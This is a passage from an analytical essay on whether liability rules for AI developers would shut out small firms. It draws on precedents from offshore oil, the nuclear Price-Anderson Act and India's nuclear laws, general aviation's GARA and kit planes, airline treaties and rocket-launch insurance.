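Catastrophes cost all three firms a similar, small share. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the shares would be 10%, 7% and 5%, which is substantial but still much less than the cost of the models. Legal bills are trivial for the large developer, even if it faces a hundred times as many suits, but they double the small start-up's costs. If liability drives out small firms, it is more likely to do so through ordinary lawsuits against companies that adapt models than through liability for catastrophes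 at the frontier.

In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, Lior (2021) disputes the claim that strict liability would leave a few rich companies in control of the industry. Lior argues that AI was already becoming concentrated and that strict liability has no substantial connection with the process. The market has since become highly concentrated without strict liability and without anyone having to pay for a catastrophe, which supports this argument. However, other causes could have concentrated the market, and strict liability could still concentrate it further.

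Lior's second point, that insurance could help small companies enter the market, has held up less well. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers struggle to price AI risks because companies don't have to report many AI incidents, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, and past losses are a poor guide when the technology changes this fast. Insurers can probably price frequent and visible accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars. But for chatbots and agents, insurers' recent behavior has made entry harder.

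### Different rules in different states

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that small developers suffer most when each state writes its own liability rules. In 2025 Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws. The House had included the moratorium in a budget bill, and the Senate later removed it. According to Weil's reply, Frazier also doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply liability consistently.

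Weil answers that Frazier confuses liability with regulation. If ten states require different safety reports, a developer has to write ten of them. Strict liability requires no reports, because a firm pays for the harm it causes whatever precautions it took. The firm has the same incentive everywhere to make the system safe enough to justify the risk. Even under negligence, the basic elements of a claim are much the same in every state.

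Weil is right about compliance work, but strict liability wouldn't make the law uniform. States could still disagree about which accidents it covers, who counts as the developer, and what damages a victim can recover. A start-up that sells online may have customers in all 50 states and would need a lawyer to work out where its exposure is greatest. That cost is mostly fixed, so it supports Frazier's concern about small firms. But it doesn't justify removing liability altogether, since a single federal liability rule would also solve the problem, and Weil accepts there is a case for such a rule.

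### The offshore drilling cap

The closest precedent for this dispute is the debate over offshore oil liability after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In April 2010 an explosion on the rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The losses ran to tens of billions of dollars, but federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs, unless it was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct. When members of Congress proposed lifting the cap, small drillers objected that only the major oil companies would survive.

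The objection was reasonable, because the $75 million cap was low enough to protect small companies. A driller worth $2 billion that caused $40 billion of damage would lose about 4% of its wealth under the cap, rather than all of it. A $20 billion cap would give an AI developer of the same size no such protection.

The oil-spill liability cap mattered little for BP. At President Obama's urging, BP set up a $20 billion fund, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, expected to pay all or nearly all of the damages regardless of fault. A company that needs the government's goodwill may have to pay far more than the law requires, so the cap may have protected small drillers more reliably than large oil companies. A large AI developer that depends on government contracts could face the same pressure to pay beyond a cap.

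Viscusi and Zeckhauser reject both a low cap and simple unlimited liability. With a low cap, companies take too many risks. With unlimited liability, fewer companies enter, and those with little to lose have the most reason to enter and act recklessly. They propose to end the $75 million cap on oil spill liability and make the oil company that holds the lease strictly liable up to its financial capacity. The company would have to show that it could cover perhaps $20 billion, counting its own assets, insurance and expected payments from its partners. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected damage beyond that amount. A company with $20 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion spill would pay $80 million a year, which is 0.1% of the $80 billion it could not cover.

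In this answer, Viscusi and Zeckhauser largely concede the small drillers' prediction. Few small drillers could have shown on their own that they could cover $20 billion, though some might have drilled in partnership with a major oil company. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the trade-off is worthwhile because the victims would have fared far worse if a medium-sized company had caused the BP spill. Congress hadn't adopted their plan or lifted the cap when they wrote in 2011, so there was no test of whether small drillers would have left.

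In AI, a $20 billion requirement would exclude almost everyone except the current leaders. An entrant could hardly meet it with insurance, since Trout thinks $20 billion is about the most coverage any company can buy, and ordinary policies exclude many of the catastrophes in question. However, Viscusi and Zeckhauser would vary the amount with the danger of the activity, so a developer of small models might need to show much less. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would still need the money before it had any customers.

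## Nuclear power: capped liability and a shared industry pool

An American company that owns a single nuclear reactor has about $16 billion in coverage to compensate accident victims, even if the company is worth far less. Most of that money would come from the owners of other reactors. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times, combines this shared pool with a liability cap and channeling.

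### How the Price-Anderson Act works

After an accident, the site's own insurance pays first. Each site must carry $500 million in coverage, the most that private insurers will sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses all commercial reactors. Only one group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the policies.

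If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors split the rest equally, wherever the accident happened. Each reactor's share, called a retrospective premium, can reach $158 million, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge that applies if the money runs short. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full amount could take almost seven years to arrive. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is

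$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

Congress has promised to consider compensation above the cap if victims need it, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

No accident has yet used up the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. But the damage from a worse accident could exceed the cap. A draft report to Congress, attached to Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), collected plant owners' estimates of what their most severe accidents would cost off-site. The estimates ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The report put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion.

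The Act protects suppliers through a form of channeling, in which the operator's insurance and the pool cover anyone a court holds responsible, including the companies that designed, built or maintained the plant. Suppliers pay nothing into the domestic pool. Victims can claim from the operator without identifying which company caused the accident, and after a severe release of radiation they don't have to prove negligence either.

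Congress created the pool only in 1975. Until then, private insurance covered the first $60 million or so and the federal government covered the rest, up to a total cap of $560 million. The first retrospective premiums were $5 million per reactor. The pool and private insurance together reached $560 million in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its license. The government had carried much of the risk for 25 years while the industry grew.

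### What companies told Congress

*Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina on a challenge to the Act, includes some of the companies' statements to Congress. Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, planned to recommend halting work on the Dresden power station if Congress didn't pass a law that session. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse warned that the company couldn't go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania without financial protection. Elmer Lindseth, the president of a Cleveland utility, called the lack of insurance or indemnity a "formidable roadblock". The head of a public power district in Nebraska described it as a major obstacle for anyone except the federal government. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million.

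These companies wanted the law, so they had reason to exaggerate, and General Electric had started work on Dresden before it had any protection. But its threat to stop was believable, because accident victims could have claimed the assets of its large, profitable business outside nuclear power.

Statements from 1974 to 1976, around the time Congress renewed the Act in December 1975, better show how much protection mattered to firms of different sizes. Some utilities said they would keep ordering reactors without the Act, and a vice president of Duke Power testified in the 1976 court case that he would recommend going ahead. Duke worried more about its suppliers. One maker of medium-sized equipment, which had very few competitors, had told Duke it would leave the nuclear business if the Act lapsed. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made tiny reactor parts and believed it was their only American supplier,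 said it would probably stop bidding. The president of Bechtel's power division predicted that small suppliers would withdraw and that small and medium-sized newcomers would find the field "essentially closed".

Under the payment formula used earlier, a small supplier worth $10 million can expect to pay at most $100 a year for a reactor that has one chance in 100,000 a year of a disaster. But the order might be worth only a few thousand dollars, and the firm couldn't buy insurance against losing everything else it owned. Even a supplier that thought the risk was tiny might reasonably have turned down the order.

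The judge concluded that utilities probably couldn't get the money, parts and engineering they needed without the Act, but struck down the cap as unfair to victims. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the cap, accepting that Congress needed a limit to draw in private companies. Neither ruling separates the effect of the cap from the effect of channeling or of the $500 million the government originally pledged. Channeling alone would have solved most of the problem for a maker of small parts.

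### What the cap is worth

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) puts it at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and $22 million after 1988, when Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion. The paper estimates the expected damage above the cap by fitting a curve to the price of insurance for the first $160 million of damage and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

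Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a reply with the same title, found a mistake that had inflated the results by a factor of four to ten. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurance covered only accidents with total damage below $160 million, but it covers the first $160 million of any accident. If f(q) describes how likely each amount of damage q is, in millions of dollars, the insurer's expected payment per reactor is

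∫₁¹⁶⁰ q f(q) dq + 160 × P(q > 160) = 0.28,

or $280,000 a year. The second term, for accidents that exceed the policy, was missing. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give corrected subsidies of $13.3 million before the change in the cap and $2.3 million after it.

Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with its own inputs. The chance of an accident above $10 billion was 0.0000008 a year, so such accidents would have to do around $2 trillion of damage or more on average to justify a subsidy of $2.3 million, about ten times the damage at Fukushima. The fitted curve seems to depend heavily on disasters larger than any on record.

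For a Canadian reactor, the same method gave a subsidy of between C$0.67 million and C$208 million a year, depending on the assumed likelihood and cost of the worst accident. The range is wide because losses can far exceed a liability cap. A $200 billion accident, for example, would exceed today's American cap by about $184 billion.

| Chance of a $200 billion accident per reactor | Expected damage above the cap |
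|---|---|
| One in 1,000,000 a year | $184,000 a year |
| One in 100,000 a year | $1.8 million a year |
| One in 10,000 a year | $18 million a year |

Most published estimates fall within or near this range. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 figure was about $600,000. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the General Accounting Office calculated $317,000 to $403,000 (in 2001 dollars) in 1975. NIRS also cites an Energy Information Administration figure of $3.05 billion for the whole industry, which would be about $28 million for each of 110 reactors.

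Anthony Heyes (Regulation, 2002) called both academic estimates unreliable, including the one he wrote with Liston-Heyes. Both assume that insurers know the true risk and price it accordingly, but Heyes thinks nobody knows it. He guessed that the subsidy was anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range can't be right. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so 30 cents would mean an annual subsidy of $2.4 billion per reactor. That would make sense only if American plants together had a $200 billion accident about once a year.

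### An owner of one reactor and an owner of twenty

The estimates also assume that every owner could pay for the whole accident. Without the Act, an owner could lose no more than its assets. Suppose one company owns a single reactor and another owns twenty, and each has $5 billion of assets per reactor, not counting the reactor that fails. Every reactor in the country has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident.

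| Expected yearly amount per reactor | Owner of one | Owner of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on its own accidents | $48,000 | $967,000 |
| Paid toward other owners' accidents | $156,000 | $124,000 |
| Net effect | Loses $108,000 | Gains $843,000 |

Without the Act, the small company would lose $5 billion after an accident and the large one $100 billion. With it, they would owe $165.9 million and $3.3 billion. The large company therefore saves much more per reactor, while the small company saves less than it can expect to pay for accidents at the other 94 reactors.

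Small owners might not be better off if Congress repealed the Act, because they might then have no suppliers. The amounts are also small next to the revenue of a large reactor, about $400 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the law instead required every owner to show that it could pay $16 billion, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser wanted for oil drillers, the pool would greatly help small owners, because it gives them that much cover for a promise to pay 1% of it.

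After an accident elsewhere, the owner of one reactor would owe the pool up to $24.7 million a year, and the owner of twenty up to $494 million. At those maximums, both would pay about 6% of revenue in this example. The draft report attached to Hanson's vote estimated from a sample of owners that they could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor a year. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might have trouble paying.

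A retrospective premium adds to the pool only as much as the plant's owner can pay when it is due. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) examined plants owned by limited liability companies, a structure that can protect a parent company from a plant's debts. If several such owners went bankrupt after an accident, the pool would hold less than the amount set by law.

### Small reactors

The charge is the same for each reactor regardless of size, so the operator of a single 120-megawatt reactor would owe as much as the operator of one ten times larger. In 2005, Congress decided that several reactors at one plant would count as one if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the operator of six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant would therefore owe $165.9 million rather than $995.6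 million. A start-up with only one such reactor would also owe $165.9 million.

The owner of a reactor smaller than 100 megawatts is not part of the pool and needs only $4.5 million to $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and the local population. The government pays for damage above that, up to a legal cap of $560 million in total. The American company NuScale has designed a plant of six 77-megawatt reactors. The plant's owner would owe no retrospective premiums, while the owner of a single reactor with the same total capacity, 462 megawatts, would owe them in full.

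These rules help new companies, since many of them are designing small reactors, but they also reward keeping reactors below a size threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been studying higher coverage for small reactors. In 2026 it proposed a rule that would speed up licensing for very small reactors and amend its insurance regulations.

### Why the industry became concentrated

Ownership of American nuclear reactors has become much more concentrated since the 1990s. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram wrote in 2012 that most companies in the industry's first four decades owned only one or two reactors. By 2012 the three largest owners controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

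Price-Anderson is a poor explanation for this consolidation. The cap and channeling had existed for 40 years before the main wave, and the pool for more than 20. The equal charge per reactor gives companies little reason to merge, because a buyer takes on the seller's obligation along with its reactor. Owners save a little on insurance by putting several reactors on one site, but a company with ten separate sites gets no discount for its size.

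Electricity deregulation fits the timing better. Many states opened their power markets in the late 1990s, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on the open market and could use the same specialists at many plants. Davis and Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% increase in the reactors' output. The large owner's bigger saving from the cap may have encouraged some purchases, but the expected amounts in the example are too small to have been a main cause.

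The fleet shrank from 110 reactors at 69 sites in 1996 to 94 at 56 sites in 2020. Each closure removes a contributor to the pool unless the owner keeps paying in.

Reactor suppliers were few from the beginning. General Electric, Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering made nearly all large American reactors. All four had the same liability protection, but not all survived as independent reactor makers. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered after 1974 and then ordered almost none for three decades. Westinghouse later acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business, and Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors.

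Capital costs and licensing explain most of why there are so few reactor suppliers. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion together. The most the pool could charge for either reactor after an accident is about 1% of its construction cost. A new supplier must also persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its design is safe before a customer can operate the reactor. Price-Anderson removed one reason to stay out of the market, but the others were enough to keep the number of suppliers small.

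### India

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 did not give suppliers this protection. It made operators liable without proof of negligence, up to 15 billion rupees (about $165 million at late-2025 exchange rates). After paying victims, the operator could recover the money from a supplier whose equipment was defective, even if their contract didn't provide for it. According to *SHANTI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, this exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter India.

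General Electric, Westinghouse and France's EDF all discussed large projects in India, but none had started building a reactor there by the end of 2025. India had six reactors under construction in late 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*, and four of them were units that Russia's state-owned Rosatom began building at Kudankulam after the 2010 law. Indian manufacturers objected to the law too, but enough of them kept working for the state-owned operator to finish several reactors of Indian design.

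So the law seems to have favored suppliers with a government behind them, but it doesn't fully explain the others' absence. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, the French industry needed a state rescue, and the Indian government thought their reactors were expensive. Local people also fought the French project. The United States and India tried to reassure suppliers with an insurance pool in 2015, but CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that it attracted little support, mainly because companies worried about its cost and their remaining liability.

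The SHANTI Act of December 2025 largely removed the problem. Operators can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone intended to cause the damage. The Act also lets private companies own and run reactors, which previously only the state could do, as Down To Earth explains. Because India made both changes at once, it will be hard to tell which one brought in any new company.

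India also replaced its single cap with five, based on the heat a reactor produces (roughly three times its electrical output).

| Thermal capacity | Cap on the operator's liability |
|---|---|
| Up to 150 megawatts | Rs 100 crore ($11 million) |
| 150 to 750 megawatts | Rs 300 crore ($33 million) |
| 750 to 1,500 megawatts | Rs 750 crore ($83 million) |
| 1,500 to 3,600 megawatts | Rs 1,500 crore ($165 million) |
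| Above 3,600 megawatts | Rs 3,000 crore ($330 million) |

Under India's old law, a reactor of only 10 megawatts had the same cap as the largest, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research group. The new caps rise roughly in proportion to capacity, which suits companies with small reactors better than the flat American charge does. The smallest operators now need a fifteenth as much insurance as before. But even the highest cap is only about 2% of the American one. The Indian government pays for damage above the operator's cap until the total reaches 300 million special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or about $410 million, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025).

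### From reactors to AI models

The evidence about small suppliers applies fairly well to AI. A firm that adapts a model or supplies one component of an AI system resembles the valve maker, since it may earn little from a product that could do enormous harm. Channeling liability to the operator would protect such a firm whatever the cap, but it would not protect a start-up that trains its own frontier model, because that start-up would be the operator.

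In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which applies the nuclear precedent to AI, Trout (2024) accepts that liability would create barriers to entry but argues, much as Lior does, that the industry tends toward monopoly anyway. The history of nuclear power partly supports this, since high costs limited the number of reactor makers despite generous liability protection. But liability would add to the existing barriers, and losing one entrant matters more in an industry with three leading firms than in one with thirty.

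A shared pool would be harder to build for AI. Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion with a modest charge per reactor because the total is split among 95 of them. If five AI developers shared the same amount equally, each would owe $3 billion, three times what would bankrupt the start-up in the earlier examples. The government also covered the gap during the nuclear pool's first seven years, and the pool's early members were mostly local monopolies that could recover their costs through electricity rates. An AI entrant that raised its prices to pay for another developer's accident would lose customers.

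Nobody can run a commercial reactor without a license, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require operators to join the pool. American law requires no license to train or release an AI model. A developer could stay out of a voluntary pool, and if it joined but stopped paying after publishing its weights, no one could shut the model down. India's experience with Rosatom also supports the earlier concern that heavy liability at home could send business to foreign developers whose assets the courts can't reach.

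Reactors are also easy to count, though the 100-megawatt threshold still produces odd results. AI models would be harder to count, because a company can release one model in five sizes, update it every month and run millions of copies. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a Fukushima-like disaster involving three reactors at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of premiums. AI accidents would be as hard to count as AI models. If criminals used the same flaw in a model to attack a thousand hospitals, a court would have to decide whether one cap covered all the attacks or a separate cap applied to each.

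## Aviation and space launch: limits on liability and new manufacturers

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most accident suits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old, but it does not limit how much a victim can collect. Over the following decade, existing manufacturers expanded and new ones entered. The Act explains the expansion much better than it explains the arrival of new manufacturers.

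### The collapse in production

General aviation covers all civil flying except the airlines. The *2012 General Aviation Statistical Databook Industry Outlook*, from the manufacturers' trade association GAMA, lists how many aircraft American factories delivered each year. These are piston aircraft (the small propeller planes that private pilots and flying schools use), turboprops and business jets.

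| Year | All aircraft | Piston | Year | All aircraft | Piston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 16,904 | 16,252 | 1986 | 1,495 | 1,123 |
| 1978 | 17,811 | 17,032 | 1987 | 1,085 | 700 |
| 1979 | 17,048 | 16,129 | 1988 | 1,212 | 695 |
| 1980 | 11,877 | 10,756 | 1989 | 1,535 | 1,110 |
| 1981 | 9,457 | 8,150 | 1990 | 1,144 | 695 |
| 1982 | 4,266 | 3,549 | 1991 | 1,021 | 613 |
| 1983 | 2,691 | 2,228 | 1992 | 941 | 593 |
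| 1984 | 2,431 | 1,991 | 1993 | 964 | 555 |
| 1985 | 2,029 | 1,563 | 1994 | 928 | 499 |

Cessna, the best-known manufacturer, stopped making piston aircraft in 1986. Beech had closed most of its single-engine piston lines by then, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

All three blamed lawsuits. Courts across the country had adopted strict liability for defective products in the 1960s and 1970s. The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review for Congress. In 1987 the three companies estimated their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. The average new single-engine piston plane cost only about $112,000 in 1990.

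In *Rhetoric and Reality*, Tarry and Truitt (1995) show why that figure is misleading. They imagine a manufacturer with 100,000 aircraft in service that builds 200 more in a year and pays $20 million for insurance. Dividing the premium by the year's output gives $100,000 per aircraft, but nearly all of the premium covers planes the company sold long ago. When sales fall, the insurance cost per new plane rises even if nobody files another lawsuit.

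Liability costs per new aircraft also rose across the industry, from about $1,600 in 1976 to $140,000 in 1986, a 90-fold increase. Most of this increase came from the fall in production that it was supposed to explain. If manufacturers had built as many planes in 1986 as in 1976, the 1986 figure would have been about $13,600.

### Lawsuits and the other suspects

Timing is the strongest argument against blaming lawsuits for the start of the collapse. Four-fifths of the fall in aircraft deliveries between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1982. A Justice Department study cited in Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) found that product liability insurance was easy to get, at declining prices, from the late 1970s through the early 1980s.

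Other causes fit these early years better. Fuel prices soared in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Sales of other expensive leisure goods that use a lot of fuel also fell. Shipments of recreational vehicles dropped 75% between 1978 and 1980, and spending on private boats dropped 66% between 1979 and 1982.

Manufacturers had also built too many planes. Tarry and Truitt describe dealers who bought aircraft to resell as prices rose, and flying schools that ordered more because veterans were rushing to train before the government ended their subsidies. When demand fell, buyers could choose from thousands of used planes that were nearly new. A light aircraft can fly for 30 years or more, and the new models offered few improvements.

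These explanations are less convincing for the later years. The economy recovered after 1982, and spending on boats briefly returned to its old level in 1985, but piston deliveries fell another 78% between 1983 and 1994. Insurance premiums rose sharply in the middle of this period. In 1986, Congress also abolished an investment tax credit that had made new planes cheaper for businesses, and the used planes were still available.

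*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales to the rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986. That seems to give liability too much weight, because much of the fall came before premiums jumped. Tarry and Truitt's conclusion that lawsuits made the slump deeper and longer but were not its main cause is more plausible. A later slump supports this conclusion. American deliveries of piston aircraft fell from 2,287 in 2006 to 746 in 2010, during another recession, although the 1994 Act was in force throughout.

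The companies survived by selling more expensive aircraft. Their revenue from piston planes fell from about $1 billion in 1978 to $81 million in 1994, while their business jet revenue rose from $378 million to $1.7 billion. Jets had higher profit margins, and they led to fewer lawsuits because professional pilots usually fly them.

### What an 18-year limit is worth

The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that don't fly scheduled passenger services. The 18-year period starts when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. A replacement part has its own 18-year period, which starts when a mechanic installs it.

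Victims can still sue over an older plane if the manufacturer hid a defect from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), if they were on the ground or traveling for medical treatment, or if a written warranty covers the claim. AVweb's *GARA* says the Act moved some of the legal risk to mechanics, aircraft owners and pilots. Many of these are small businesses or individuals, like the deployers who might be sued instead if a law shielded AI developers.

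The manufacturers first asked for a broader bill. Ed Bolen, then a Senate aide, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that they narrowed it to what they most needed, a time limit. They were winning most suits over old planes, but each suit cost about $500,000 to defend.

This type of limit is worth most to a company with many old products in use. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) calculates that manufacturers stopped being liable for 65% of the general aviation fleet as soon as the Act took effect, and for about 85% within a decade. If the manufacturer in Tarry and Truitt's example had a typical fleet, and its insurer charged the same for every plane, it would save $13 million a year. A new company that had sold 200 planes would pay $40,000 a year at the same rate and save nothing. Cirrus, the most successful entrant, delivered its first certified plane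 in 1999, so none of its certified planes reached the age limit until 2017.

An entrant's investors might still value the distant protection, but not very much. If a plane flies for 28 years with the same risk each year, the last ten years account for 36% of the expected claims. Discounted at 10% a year to the date of sale, their share is

(1.1⁻¹⁸ − 1.1⁻²⁸) ÷ (1 − 1.1⁻²⁸) ≈ 12%.

The Act therefore removes about an eighth of the expected liability on a new plane, whoever builds it. It also relieves the older companies of claims on planes they have already sold.

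The 1994 Act barred some victims from bringing suits that might have succeeded. In 1979 a Beech Bonanza with a V-shaped tail broke up in the air and killed its pilot, Joseph Beyer. Beech had known of concerns about the tail since the 1950s, and a jury found the design defective. The plane was 23 years old, so had the 1994 Act applied, the family could have sued only under one of its exceptions, such as the one for hiding defects.

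A similar limit would be of little use to most AI developers, because they usually replace their models within a year or two. It would be more useful to developers that publish their weights, because copies of those models may stay in use for as long as people want them, just as a Cessna may still be flying after 40 years.

### Kit aircraft

Before Congress acted, new firms had entered the market by selling planes as kits for customers to assemble. From 1989 to 1992, kit planes accounted for more new single-engine registrations than factory-built planes did, according to GAO.

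Selling kits reduced the costs of liability and certification. The buyer who assembled the plane was legally its builder, which made it harder to hold the kit company responsible for an accident. Many of these companies also had too few assets to be worth suing. An amateur who does most of the building can fly the plane under an experimental certificate, so the kit company doesn't have to prove to the FAA that its design meets the standards for factory-built aircraft.

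Nelson and Drews attribute the growth of kit planes to liability, which raised the price of factory-built planes. Tarry and Truitt add that many kits performed better and let buyers choose their own electronics. Lower certification costs would also have attracted small companies under any liability rules, so the growth of kits is only partly evidence of the effect of lawsuits.

Like a kit-plane company, an open-weight developer leaves the last stage of production to the customer. But the law limits what people can do with a home-built plane. Its owner generally can't carry paying passengers in it, and a flying school can't simply buy a fleet of them. To sell planes for those uses, a kit company had to certify a design and build a factory.

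Cirrus did this. The brothers Alan and Dale Klapmeier had founded the company in 1984 to sell a kit plane. Lancair, another kit company, created the business that became Columbia Aircraft.

The FAA charges little for certification itself, but the engineering, test aircraft and flight tests are expensive, and most of that cost is fixed. The table uses GAMA's delivery numbers through 2012 and an illustrative certification cost of $50 million for each company's design, which is not a reported figure.

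| Company | Piston aircraft delivered | Certification cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrus | 5,324, from 1999 | $9,400 |
| Columbia | 636, from 2000 to 2007 | $79,000 |
| Liberty | 132, from 2005 to 2011 | $379,000 |
| Adam | 9, from 2005 to 2007 | $5.6 million |

Columbia's cost per plane would have been about the same as the liability costs the old manufacturers complained of in 1987. The 1994 Act did not reduce it.

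### Who returned and who entered

On the day President Clinton signed the Act, Cessna's chairman announced that the company would make piston aircraft again. Cessna opened a factory in Independence, Kansas, and restarted production in 1996. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995 as New Piper, and Beech increased production.

The Act made these companies easier to run and to sell. Bolen says nobody had wanted to buy Piper because nobody could estimate how much lawsuits over its old planes would cost. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

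It is less clear why the relief would lead Cessna to build more planes, since the company would have owed the same amount for its old aircraft whether or not it made new ones. Tarry and Truitt suspect a political bargain, in which manufacturers promised jobs in return for the law. State and local governments also gave Cessna free land, tax breaks, subsidized training and $20 million in cash.

Deliveries of American piston planes rose from 499 in 1994 to 1,913 in 2000. GAO asked six experts why, and they rated the Act as the most important reason, followed by the strong economy and the spread of shared ownership of business jets. Three of the six worked for aviation associations, including GAMA, which had lobbied for the Act. The average new piston plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994 after inflation, partly because manufacturers were adding better technology.

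The recovery was also much smaller than the industry had predicted. Cessna alone had promised more than 2,000 piston planes a year, according to Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA*, but it delivered at most 912 in any year through 2012. General Aviation News' *The bottom line* (2005) found that even GAMA no longer knew how much liability added to the price of a plane, so it was hard to check whether the Act had reduced that cost.

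Bolen thinks the Act probably encouraged the Klapmeiers to certify an aircraft. But according to Cirrus Design's history, the company began building its research center in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1993, the year before the Act passed. The Klapmeiers may have expected the Act to pass, but they can't have counted on it, since earlier bills had failed for years.

The Act may have helped Cirrus indirectly. A new aircraft company has to buy engines and other parts from suppliers, which had decades of old products in service. The Act protects these suppliers too, and one that no longer feared suits over a 1955 engine had less reason to leave the business. Small nuclear suppliers got the same kind of benefit from the Price-Anderson Act. The government also began a research program in 1994 to develop new technology for small planes.

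Cessna's return at first made the market more concentrated. The company went from making no piston planes to accounting for half of worldwide deliveries in GAMA's 1999 figures, which leave out the Austrian manufacturer Diamond. By 2006 Cessna's share had fallen to 31%, while Cirrus had 26%, Diamond 16% and Columbia 7%. The Herfindahl index fell from about 3,010 in 1999 to about 2,050 in 2006, and including Diamond in the 1999 figures would make the fall only a little smaller.

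Later acquisitions undid some of this. Columbia went bankrupt in 2007, and Cessna bought its designs. Columbia had delivered 185 planes in 2006, but Cessna delivered only eight of the same models in 2010. The recession accounts for much of that fall, though total piston deliveries fell by only two-thirds. In 2014 Cessna's parent, Textron, bought Beechcraft, which put two of the three old leaders under one owner. Chinese companies bought Cirrus in 2011 and Diamond in 2017.

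So the Act mostly helped incumbents, but it didn't prevent new companies from entering the market. The entrants had new designs to sell and few old planes that could expose them to lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok's study doesn't establish how much the Act mattered to these entrants, because it examines how pilots behave when they lose the right to sue, not which companies enter.

### Airlines

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 generally capped what an international airline owed for each passenger killed or injured at 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. Governments agreed to the cap partly to protect a young industry that had trouble buying insurance.

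The Warsaw Convention capped an airline's liability at about $8,300 for each passenger, rather than setting one cap for the whole accident. An airline owed at most $83,000 for an accident with ten passengers on board and about $1.7 million for one with 200. A small airline could therefore benefit as much as a large one, unlike the small firm under the $20 billion cap in the earlier example. The Warsaw cap didn't cover aircraft manufacturers, which gave families a reason to sue them instead.

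As the industry grew, governments and airlines gave up most of this protection. Airlines flying to or from the United States accepted a limit of $75,000 per passenger in 1966. The European Union abolished the limits for its own airlines in 1997, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 did much the same internationally. An airline now owes proven damages up to roughly $200,000 per passenger even if it was not at fault. It also owes any damages above that amount unless it can show that it wasn't negligent.

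Low-cost airlines such as Ryanair and easyJet grew into some of Europe's largest after liability limits ended there, mainly because they were newly free to choose their routes and fares. Still, their growth shows that unlimited liability need not keep new companies out when insurers understand the risk and will cover it.

### Rocket launches

Since 1988, federal law has required American launch companies to insure against claims from the public up to the maximum probable loss. The FAA calculates this amount for each launch so that the probability of a greater loss should be less than one in ten million. The required insurance can't exceed $500 million or the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable price, whichever is less. Launch companies have neither a simple cap on their liability nor a time limit on it.

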